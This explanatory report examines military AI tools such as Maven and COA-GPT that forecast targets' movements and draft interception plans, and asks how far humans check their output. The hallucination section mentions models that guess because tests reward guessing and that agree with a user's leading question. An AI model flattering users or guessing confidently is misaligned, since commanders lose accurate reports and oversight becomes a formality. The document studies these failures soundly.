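# AI tools that forecast a target's movements and draft interception plans: how reliable they are and how far humans check them

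## What these tools are asked to do, and the terms needed to judge them

Armed forces now use AI software to estimate where a ship, vehicle or military unit will go next, and to draft plans for intercepting it. Much of this software has a chatbot interface, so an officer can type a question in ordinary English and get a map, a forecast and a few options. Its makers promote it largely for its speed. Outsiders can't easily establish whether the answers are right, or whether anyone checks them before acting, because armed forces publish little about how the systems work or how they tested them.

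Take a plain case. A navy suspects a cargo ship of carrying weapons. The ship is at sea and could make for any of three ports. An analyst asks the software where it will go and how a patrol could stop it. The answer might put the northern port at 60%, the eastern at 25% and the southern at 15%, with a proposal to station a patrol vessel off the northern port. (These figures, like the others about this ship below, are invented.)

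This kind of software is a **decision-support tool**. It gives a person information, forecasts or options for a decision but does not carry the decision out. The percentages are a **movement forecast**, an estimate of where a target will go next, including possible escape routes. The ship might, for instance, turn back or transfer its cargo to smaller boats before reaching port. The proposal to station a patrol vessel is a **course of action** (COA in military usage), a proposed way of carrying out a task that states who does what, where, when and with what. An **interception plan** is a course of action for reaching, stopping, boarding or striking a moving target.

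These outputs draw on doctrine and live intelligence. **Doctrine** is a military's written account of how forces normally fight, move and plan. **Live intelligence** means reports and sensor data that arrive while people are still deciding, such as a radar track from ten minutes ago.

### How staffs did the work before AI

Military staffs forecast targets' movements and planned interceptions with maps and overlays before there was software for the job, and the procedure is still in the manuals. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate hand-built decision trees.

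The US Army's version, in *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019), has four steps: define the environment, describe its effects on operations, evaluate the threat, and determine the threat's courses of action. For the last step, American joint doctrine in *JP 2-01.3* has the staff identify the adversary's likely objectives, list all the courses open to it, then evaluate and rank each one. By custom, the staff tells the commander about at least the most likely course and the most dangerous one. The most dangerous course is the one that would do the most harm, even if it is improbable. For the cargo ship, the northern port is the most likely destination, but the southern port could be the most dangerous if buyers are waiting on the quay there. A tool that returns only the most probable destination leaves out the most dangerous course, which a competent staff officer would include.

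Forecasting starts with the target's habits. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines an "adversary template" as a model of how an adversary prefers to operate, drawn up without regard to the surroundings. Staff then fit that model to the weather and terrain, a step that an older US Army intelligence course explains in *PART C*. The method suits an opponent with drilled habits, but a smuggler has no published doctrine, and a captain who knows that the navy is watching has a reason to change his habits.

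*PART B* of the same course covers the "event template", which marks where and when to look for the enemy and which activities to look for. Staff can use it to test their forecast. For example, if they expect the ship to head north, it should pass a certain headland by midnight. If it has not, they know the forecast was wrong while there is still time to respond.

Planners compare their own options only after that. Under Sri Lanka Navy doctrine, staff war-game each friendly course of action against selected enemy ones, playing through the moves to find weaknesses. They then score the remaining options against set criteria. The U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* keeps analysis, comparison and approval as separate steps, so that options are scrutinized before they are approved.

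The older methods are not a gold standard either. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that analysts have adequately validated few tactical or operational models beyond those based on physics. A fair test compares an AI forecast with one made by a tired staff with the same reports and deadline.

### Three places for an error

An answer about the cargo ship can be wrong in its facts, its forecast or its plan, and it helps to distinguish these errors.

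*The facts about the target* may be wrong. The position report may be stale or faked, the software may have linked the suspicion to the wrong ship, or there may be no weapons aboard. Chatbots add another risk because they run on a **language model**, an AI system trained to continue text, which can answer questions, summarise reports and call other software. It sometimes produces a **hallucination**, a statement that its sources do not support, which looks like any other statement in a fluent summary.

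A forecast of a ship's movement can be wrong even when every fact behind it is right. If a tool gives a 60% chance that the ship will go north and it goes east, that one miss does not discredit the forecast, since good forecasts of 60% fail four times in ten. The tool should be judged on its **calibration**, which is how closely its stated probabilities match outcomes over many cases. Things it calls 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. Even a well-calibrated tool leaves some doubt that no amount of data will remove. Probasco and colleagues compare answering the question "Where will the enemies move?" to guessing an opponent's next throw in rock, paper, scissors.

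Even if a ship heads north as forecast, the patrol vessel may lack the fuel to reach it or have no boarding team. **Viability** means that assessors judge a plan could be carried out with the forces, time and conditions given. American planners have official tests for plans, among them adequacy (can it accomplish the mission within the guidance given?), acceptability (is it proportionate, worth the cost and lawful?) and completeness. The Department of Defense's definitions of these three do not mention whether the intelligence behind the plan is true, so a plan can pass all three tests and still target the wrong ship.

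Errors in the facts, the forecast and the plan compound. Suppose the facts are right 90% of the time, the forecast is right 60% of the time when the facts are, and the plan works 80% of the time when both are. Then the patrol stops a ship that is carrying weapons in only 43% of cases (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8), even though each step succeeds more often than not. Splitting the patrol between the northern and eastern ports raises the chance of covering the right port from 60% to 85%. But if the smaller force at each port succeeds only 60% of the time, the total rises only to 46% (0.9 × 0.85 × 0.6).

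These errors also differ in their consequences and in when staff can find them. A wrong forecast usually wastes a patrol, while a wrong fact can get an innocent crew boarded or, in a war, killed. Staff can check a fact beforehand if they have another source, and someone who knows the boats can find flaws in a plan before it starts. They can check a forecast only against later events, so they can judge its reliability in advance only if someone has kept a record of past forecasts.

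Probasco and colleagues group the tasks that vendors and governments propose for these tools in much the same way: situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. They found that advertised products often span more than one category. This is convenient for users but makes the output harder to judge, because a map can show a ship's reported position and its predicted track in the same colour without marking which one was observed.

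### Approval, checking and autonomy

**Approval** is a person's consent to an output, whether or not they have examined the evidence for it. In an **independent check**, someone able to reject the output tests it against evidence that the tool did not supply or interpret.

A commander who reads the tool's summary, looks at its map and orders the patrol out has approved the plan without checking it. A second officer who relies on the same screen adds another approval but still no check. An aircraft crew that flies over and reads the name on the ship's stern does check the facts, provided that somebody will call off the patrol if the name is wrong. Many real cases fall in between, such as an officer who opens the raw radar picture behind a summary and so no longer relies on the tool's interpretation, but still relies on its selection of what to show.

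*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in which an officer describes how he agreed with an algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He approved them quickly, but we can't tell from this whether any were wrong or whether somebody else had tested them. His description does show why a rule requiring human approval guarantees less than it seems to, particularly given **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

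A decision-support tool also differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. Wood and colleagues treat the two separately because criticisms of one do not always apply to the other. Probasco and colleagues likewise exclude missile guidance and drone swarm control, and consider only cases where a human uses an AI system to make a decision.

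The boundary depends on how a tool is used as much as on its software. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026; CJADC2 is the Pentagon's scheme for connecting its sensors, weapons and commanders), a former senior defence official contrasted a platform that comes up with targets for humans to review with one that the military uses to do its targeting, and called the second "a big deal". If nobody reviews the targets properly, there is little practical difference between the two.

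### From drone video to a general planning platform

The best-known American system, Project Maven, began with a much narrower job. The Pentagon formally approved it in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. According to Kraus, the team had algorithms in Somalia before the end of that year, but the special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. Later the software was occasionally useful, and once it picked out a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong. That figure belongs to early models and is no guide to today's, but it covers only a simple question of fact, whether an object in the picture is a person or a vehicle.

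From 2018 Palantir, a data-analysis company, worked on a platform to display the detections alongside other intelligence. This became the **Maven Smart System**, which much of the US military now uses to view intelligence, nominate targets and compare options. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study based on interviews with the corps, officials and contractors, attributes part of the system's success to direct access to the operational environment, with steady feedback. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Kraus writes, the corps used Maven to help it pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, 70 on some days and 267 on the record day. These figures don't show how many of the targets were correctly identified.

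These tools began to include chatbots in 2023. That April, Palantir demonstrated its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which AI News (2023) described as able to run language models on classified networks. Another demonstration in early 2023, of Scale AI's Donovan, resembled the cargo-ship case. Thompson (2026) writes in *Integrated AI* that an operator asked the assistant for ships that were out of pattern and for courses of action in the Taiwan Strait, and that it suggested three courses of action, including a fly-past by a patrol aircraft.

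Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would integrate Claude, Anthropic's language model, into software for US intelligence and defence agencies, according to NDTV's summary of a Wired investigation. By October 2026, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was saying that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI, with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). After such a change, an error rate measured with the old model may not hold for the new one, even if the analyst's screen looks the same.

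By March 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function, was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a "program of record", which gives it a settled line in the defence budget. A Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September, a period that included the war against Iran. An agreement of 1 October then opened the system to every Marine Corps command, including reserves, as Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports. Maven's uses have also widened to include modelling and simulation, logistics and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's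 *Cameron Stanley*, a profile of the Pentagon's AI chief.

Other makers sell comparable products, and most of the public information about them is sales material. Scale AI promised that Donovan would let staff "understand, plan, and act in minutes instead of weeks", according to an announcement carried by Intelligence Community News, *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*. A later Scale AI advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, gives no figure for errors. GovCon Wire reported that the Pentagon has signed a five-year, $100 million agreement that includes Donovan, which is good evidence of demand but doesn't show that the product is accurate. Probasco and colleagues also list Anticipe, from the French company Thales, which combines a war-gaming tool with machine learning, and a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System" from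 StarSee in China. They had no exact information on how any of these systems work. Palantir's own claims need the same care, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat them without scrutiny. One exception is the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Its article *Войну вписывают в единый интерфейс* ("War is being fitted into a single interface") reported a Palantir engineer's claim that 20 people with Maven could do the work of about 2,000 intelligence analysts, and added that nobody had independently confirmed it. Russia adopted its own command system, Sozvezdie-M2, in 2015, but Kommersant found almost no public information about its rollout after 2020.

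## From an analyst's question to a proposed plan

The makers of these tools publish little about how a typed question becomes a plan. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) found few public technical details or test results for any system that automates the whole job, even though one of the three researchers works for South Korea's defence ministry and another for its defence research agency. CSIS, a Washington think tank, produced the fullest public account of the Maven Smart System, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by piecing together Pentagon demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. Palantir's online manuals add detail, but they cover its general software, and Maven's settings may differ.

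### From sensor to record

The chain starts with incoming data. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. For the cargo ship, the data might come from coastal radar, satellite pictures, the ship's own position broadcasts and a tip from a port agent. The analyst sees the data as symbols on a map. A symbol can be two minutes or two hours old, and an empty patch of sea can mean that no ship is there or that no sensor was covering the area.

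Computer-vision models, which are separate from the language model behind the chatbot, then label the objects in the pictures. In Maven the label appears as a yellow box around the object, and a person is supposed to validate it. The boxes show only what the model found, so a reviewer can reject a false detection fairly easily but would have to search the rest of the image to find a missed ship. The software was meant to spare analysts that search. Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery.

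The detections also come from more than one maker, and two detectors can draw identical boxes even when their error rates are very different. Palantir described in March 2026 how Maven can take in detections from another company's AI and let a chatbot query them. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that NATO chose Maven in 2025. NATO is adding outside products too, and AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that ten more prototypes were on the way.

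Next, the software links records that seem to concern the same thing and keeps them in a common data store. Staff used to do this by hand. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said in March 2026 that his people once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

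That saves work, but it hides a judgement. An analyst who carried a radar contact from one screen to another had to decide whether it was the ship in the tip. Now the software makes the match and the analyst sees a single record. If the match is wrong, an innocent ship is suspected of carrying weapons, and the later steps treat the match as correct. Linking records can also make one source look like two, for instance when an ally's report repeats the same port agent's tip.

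### From question to options

The analyst then types a question. Before the language model answers, the software gives it relevant documents or records to draw on, a step called **retrieval**. According to Palantir's *Retrieval context*, the company's chatbots can do this anew for every message. Whoever sets up the chatbot can supply a fixed set of records or have the software pick a set number that are closest in meaning to the question. The software can pass on whole documents or only their most relevant passages.

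Suppose the software fetches a page of doctrine on boarding and the five closest reports. A sixth report, just below the cutoff, says the ship changed its name last month, but the analyst doesn't see it. The software also passes on only the parts of a stored record that it can print as text, leaving out media such as pictures. The language model can read that a detector found a cargo ship, but it can't see the image, so it can't tell if the label is wrong.

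The model also has to interpret the analyst's request and choose which other software to call. Palantir's *Tools* lists six kinds of call, including a search of the records, a stored calculation, a change to the records, and a pause to ask the user for clarification. The designer decides whether changes to the records happen automatically or need the user's confirmation. "How could we stop it?" might mean board the ship, divert it or block the harbour. If the model picks the wrong meaning without pausing for clarification, its answer may be accurate but useless. A "View reasoning" panel lets the user inspect how the model arrived at a response. This can help the user spot a misinterpreted question, but the panel adds no outside evidence, so reading it is not an independent check.

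Ordinary route and resource calculations fill in the options. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, the user picks a detected target and compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. If the task needs a forecast of where the target is heading, it is used at this step too. The arithmetic is the most dependable part of the chain, but it is only as good as its inputs, and the screen shows a definite arrival time even when those inputs are out of date. Suppose the cargo ship is 90 nautical miles from the northern port at 12 knots, and the patrol vessel is 120 miles away at 20 knots. The patrol needs 6 hours and the ship 7.5, so the patrol arrives an hour and a half earlier. But if the ship's position was already two hours old, the ship is 24 miles closer and docks half an hour before the patrol gets there.

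The software then ranks the options. CSIS describes an algorithm in Maven that proposes and ranks assets for a strike. The ranking depends on which factors the designers included and how heavily they weighted each one. If speed counts most, the nearest patrol vessel ranks first even if it has no boarding team. The user sees the top-ranked options and may never learn which ones the software discarded.

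Last, the options go to a commander. Stanley showed this step in a March 2026 demonstration of Maven, and a critical Truthdig article, *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, quotes him describing how to move a detection into the targeting workflow: "left click, right click, left click". At this stage, the commander can't see the age of the position report, how well the records matched or how uncertain the detection was unless somebody chose to include that information. Park and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own design, where poor intelligence work leads to poor predictions of the enemy's actions, and then to plans that fail.

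Approval can also trigger more automated steps than it used to. In May 2026, Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes that the company can automate the steps after a person approves a target, up to connecting the sensor to the weapon, according to Rozouvan in *Special Report*. In one example, the pilot would only have to release the missile. That pilot would be the last person who could stop an error and would have the least time to look for one. Palantir's UK defence lead said that a human stays in the loop and that the military decides how much to automate, within the law.

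### Why a language model goes beyond its sources

A language model learns to produce text that resembles its training text, and a false sentence can resemble it as closely as a true one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this on a mathematical footing. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort one half from the other. They prove that the share of errors in what the model writes is at least about twice the share of statements that it sorts wrongly. (The exact bound subtracts two corrections, which are small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones and the model is well calibrated.)

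A language model can easily learn to tell correct statements from errors when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The owner and usual ports of a small cargo ship are the same kind of fact.

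Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose the model is 60% sure of the ship's owner. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing earns 0.6 points on average. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would lose 3 points on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 9), and the model would do better to say "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for that answer.

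Another cause is that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts. An analyst who asks "It's going north, isn't it?" may get a yes for that reason alone.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Such a system would be safe but nearly useless to an analyst with a new question, so in practice the argument is about how often a tool should decline to answer. There is some hope because larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, though designers decide whether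 to show them on the screen.

### What retrieval cures

Retrieval gives the model information that its training text doesn't contain, such as this morning's radar track, so it can copy the position from the report instead of guessing. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, say that retrieval makes answers more factual, but that some answers still contradict the retrieved sources or go beyond them. This happens even when the model has the relevant evidence in its prompt, according to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026).

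One reason is that the model also draws on what it learned in training, which can conflict with the retrieved text. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) cites research in which even leading models frequently ignored the retrieved text when the two conflicted. If a port closed last month but years of training text describe it as busy, the model may still treat it as a likely destination, even with the closure notice in its prompt.

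Models also fill gaps in their sources with sensible additions. In an example from *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026), a model's answer included a method for making sesame milk by grinding the seeds to a powder and mixing them with water. The answer cited a passage for this, although the passages never directly gave the method. The method might well be right, but in an intelligence summary, a similar addition, such as a stop to load cargo, would read like something a source had reported.

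Palantir's chatbots display a citation whenever the language model writes a reference in the required format, so somebody still has to open the cited document and check whether it supports the sentence.

Instructions help keep a model's answers faithful to its sources. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a test in which the model was told to use only the retrieved passages and to flag insufficient evidence. Its answers scored about 0.9 out of 1 for faithfulness with every retrieval method. But the score counts only contradictions, so an invented detail that no passage mentions does not lower it. When the researchers supplied no passages, the score rose to 0.978. A navy that sees a faithfulness score in a vendor's brochure should ask whether it counts unsupported details as well as contradictions.

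*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that most other remedies also lower the error rate on average without guaranteeing anything. Some methods give strong guarantees by forcing the model to copy its source word for word. Copying would suit a position report or a paragraph of doctrine, but it can't make the report true, and it can't supply a forecast, because no document records where the ship will be tomorrow.

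### Palantir's demonstration, query by query

Palantir's best-known demonstration, a video released in 2023, shows most of the steps from an analyst's question to a proposed plan. Wired reviewed it in March 2026 in the investigation that NDTV summarised. The video is scripted and the scenario is fictional, and CSIS notes that it illustrated capabilities Palantir was still planning. It is good evidence of how the company expects people to use the software, but no evidence of how well it works.

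In Palantir's demonstration, an operator watching eastern Europe gets an alert that an enemy is massing equipment near friendly forces, and asks for more details. A satellite image appears with an enemy tank marked on it. A separate object-detection model found the tank, not the language model. *Battlefield Chat*, an account of the demonstration, points out that Palantir didn't specify which detection model it used. The chatbot only passes the result along, in the same window and the same confident style as everything else.

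The operator then asks which enemy units are in the region. Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* quotes narration in which the operator uses AI "to build out a likely unit formation". The result is a guess about a whole unit based on a little equipment. Intelligence staff make such guesses all the time, but if the commander's briefing omits the word "likely", it presents the guess as an identification.

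The operator then requests better pictures. A Reaper drone flies over and streams video, in which the operator sees a T-80 tank. This is the only point in the story at which anyone gathers new evidence. It falls short of an independent check because the video comes through the same platform, but the operator could still see if the detector was wrong. The video confirms only the tank, not the rest of the supposed formation.

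The operator now asks for three courses of action to target the equipment, and the software offers an F-16, long-range artillery, or infantry with Javelin anti-tank missiles. All three are ways of attacking the tank, and none involves continuing to watch it or moving the friendly troops. The operator asked only for ways to target it, but a commander who sees only the list might not know that.

The software sends the options up the chain of command, and the commander chooses the infantry. The software then produces a battle plan with a route to the tank, and it can report whether the troops nearby have enough Javelins. The route's safety depends on how accurately enemy positions have been estimated, and that estimate may rely partly on the guess about the formation. Finally, the commander has a specialist jam the tank's communications.

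Vice complained that the human in the video does little more than ask the chatbot what to do and approve the answer. That's mostly fair, except for the drone flight, but a short sales video wouldn't show the arguments a real staff might have between steps. Vice and *Battlefield Chat* also raised concerns about the small open-source language models in the demonstration. Those concerns are now out of date, since Maven later ran on Claude, a far stronger model.

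Some of what Palantir imagined now exists. A Pentagon spokesperson says in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that Maven can sift large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. During the war against Iran, daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A single exchange with a chatbot can use several hundred. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what this use produced.

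### COA-GPT, a planner with its instructions published

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an early planner and includes its instructions. The planner connects OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to a battle scenario in the video game StarCraft II, in which a task force has to cross a river by its bridges, destroy the enemy on the far side and seize an objective.

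The model receives a one-sentence mission, a description of the terrain with the coordinates of four bridges, and the type and exact position of every unit on both sides. Some runs used a version of GPT-4 that could also process a picture of the battlefield. A standing instruction allows the model two commands. One moves a unit to a point and has it fight whatever it meets on the way, and the other has it attack a specific enemy unit. The model must give every friendly unit a command.

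The doctrine is a few sentences pasted into that instruction. They list six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, along with four offensive tasks and three defensive ones, but don't explain how to carry out any of them. The system doesn't use retrieval, so anything else the model knows about these manoeuvres and tasks comes from its training.

Within seconds the model returns one or more courses of action, each with a name, a summary and a command for every unit, and the software draws the moves on a map. The template requires the summary to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable and suitable, criteria similar to the official tests that American planners apply. The same model writes both the plan and the justification for it. Because the summary comes before the unit commands in the template, the model writes the justification before it has assigned any units.

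A person revises the plan by typing comments. To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments each time. The first told the model to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second told it to assign one bridge to the scout alone and split the other ground units into two groups to go after the enemy artillery. The model rewrote the plan after each comment. Only after the person approved the result did the software run it through the game several times and report the score and the losses. That order is odd if the simulation is meant to inform the approval, but an army could easily reverse it.

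The scenario leaves out much of what makes interception hard. The model receives the true position of every enemy unit, so the scenario doesn't test how the planner would handle a stale or false report. The enemy holds fixed positions or flies a fixed patrol, so there is little movement to forecast. Newer designs try to improve the planning. *IFPV* (2026) uses one group of language-model agents to write the plan and a separate module to test it against a simulated adversary, because plans that a model writes in one go often contain poorly coordinated or impossible actions.

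### Agent Network: options that nobody asked for

In COA-GPT and Palantir's demonstration, a person asks for the options. Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, removes that step. Its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners in the project, which builds on work by Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra.

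Unrequested alerts aren't new (Palantir's 2023 video opens with one), but they now come with a set of options. An analyst who already suspects the cargo ship has their own reasons, and may notice when the tool's answer doesn't fit them. An officer who receives an alert about an unfamiliar ship, with three ways to intercept it, starts with only the reasons the tool provides.

Scanning everything also produces false alarms, even with a good detector. Suppose 10,000 ships pass in a day and ten of them carry weapons. If the agents catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag only 1% of the ships without weapons, they will raise about 109 alerts, of which 100 are false. Only one alert in twelve is real, and every alert comes with a plan. Nobody will ask about the tenth ship carrying weapons, because the agents didn't flag it.

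The Department of War says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That may be true of the final choice, but software that narrows 10,000 ships to the few a commander hears about has already done much of the selecting. The department also promises rigorous testing and oversight but has so far given no results or standards.

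Outside observers disagree on whether agents can do this work. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model can do only so much computation per token and must hallucinate when a task needs more. His argument applies to what a model works out unaided, and is weaker when the model hands the route calculation to ordinary software. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, has seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worries more about a confident agent that keeps no log and has no human responsible for the decision. Defence staff can already build their own agents. A Pentagon intelligence security official who is not directly involved in Agent Network welcomed that, but told Defense One that tracking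 how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

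## Three views on relying on these tools

Most of the public argument about relying on these tools concerns the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, mainly its airstrikes. Much of it also applies to intercepting ships, because in both cases an officer approves what the software proposes. However, an airstrike can't be undone, whereas a navy that boards the wrong cargo ship can usually apologise and leave.

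Pentagon leaders and Palantir say the tools help commanders make better decisions sooner. Critics, many of them academics and human-rights researchers, reply that nobody can properly check output that arrives so fast. Cautious adopters, mainly defence researchers and officers, would rely on a tool only for tasks it has been tested on.

### More and better options, sooner

Put as strongly as possible, the supporters' case runs like this:

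1. Modern sensors collect more than any staff can read, and tired people miss things.
2. What they miss, or find too late, costs lives.
3. The tools search the material in seconds and offer more options than a staff could draft in the time.
4. A person still makes every decision to use force.
5. So commanders who use the tools make better decisions, and hand none of them to a machine.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, emphasized the first point to a House subcommittee in May. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), he recalls analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for "tiny anomalies that could signal major threats". He cites the "high cost of human fatigue" and describes Maven as a set of tools that "amplify human judgment". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned at the same hearing that American service members "will pay the price in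 combat" if the country loses its technological lead (Rev, *Military Innovation Hearing*, transcript).

The best example of how delay could kill comes from military aviation. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat warnings to cockpits from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers 100 to 150 nautical miles in the time the older warnings took, so they could easily arrive after the missile. Supporters can also defend this use more easily than targeting, where a mistake can kill a family, because a false warning usually just makes a crew take a detour.

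Slow human planning also has a bad record. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) mention NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. Slow planning can also mean missing the chance to act. The invented cargo ship was seven and a half hours from the northern port, so it would dock before a staff that took eight hours to agree on a plan could intercept it.

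Supporters insist that humans make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs US Central Command and led the war against Iran, said in a video on 11 March that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* quotes him saying in the same video that AI helps leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to Lyngaas (2026) in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe, attributes the improvement in decision-making to newer language models, which he says have moved from summarising to reasoning. *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (2026), from the Bulgarian outlet Banker, reports his view that this lets military staff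 make far more decisions, and make them faster.

Mosley's claim is about how many decisions people make and how quickly, not how well they make them. Stanley says that AI can sift data "often more accurately" than an analyst alone, but he gives no accuracy figure. His evidence is that American forces struck about 13,000 targets and that the work got faster. The times vary from "days into seconds" for targeting to "weeks to hours" for synchronising it across the region, and neither shows how long a person looked at a target. Stanley told the subcommittee that the question was now "not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users. Supporters can also cite an Air Force exercise in which AI scored 97% for "tactical viability" and people 48%, figures that Common Dreams reports in a hostile opinion piece.

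### Approval without examination

Critics accept that a person gives the final approval. They doubt that it achieves much:

1. The tools produce recommendations faster than anyone can examine them.
2. Commanders spend the time saved on striking more targets, and not on examining each one for longer.
3. An officer with a minute to spare, and only the tool's own account of a target, will nearly always accept it.
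4. Approval of that kind rarely catches an error, though the officer remains responsible for the result.
5. So the human decision becomes a formality.

Hardly anyone disputes that these tools are fast, and the Pentagon advertises their speed. Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University who studies how armed forces find and strike targets, said that the machine makes recommendations "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought". The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* quotes the remark from the Guardian. Jones was talking only about recommendations, and an officer can take as long as the commander allows to approve one.

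The argument therefore depends heavily on what commanders do with the time they save. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at a British defence think tank, says in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly". Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, described the same pressure at the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. He said that people start asking for more targets about two weeks into every American conflict. He used to say that AI would give analysts some time back to review their work, but he is now "not sure" because the pressure to do more has become so intense. His doubt carries more weight than an opponent's would because he worked on Project Maven in its early days and still expects much from military AI.

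David Leslie, an ethicist at Queen Mary University of London who has watched demonstrations of military AI, warns of "cognitive off-loading", according to The Decoder. He says the people who must decide on a strike can feel detached from its consequences because a machine has already done the analysis.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, makes the critics' case most fully in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (2026). He distinguishes two kinds of delay that Maven removed. Copying target data from one spreadsheet to another was simply inefficient, but some sign-offs between phases were there so that somebody would look again, and cutting them removed a check. He argues that when an officer has about seventy seconds to decide, the design "inherently biases decisions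 toward approval", even when confidence in the target is low.

Feldstein cites a 2024 Pentagon goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. The two figures are consistent if twenty people share the work, each making fifty decisions an hour. That goal is alarming, but it isn't a record of what happened in Iran. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he reached a similar number from the thousand strikes of the war's first day. That calculation assumes one person reviewed all the targets in a row, which would allow 86 seconds each. Twenty reviewers working around the clock would have had nearly half an hour per target. Staff also vet many targets before a war begins, while targets that turn up during the fighting may get only minutes, as Shanahan explained. The number of strikes therefore can't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target.

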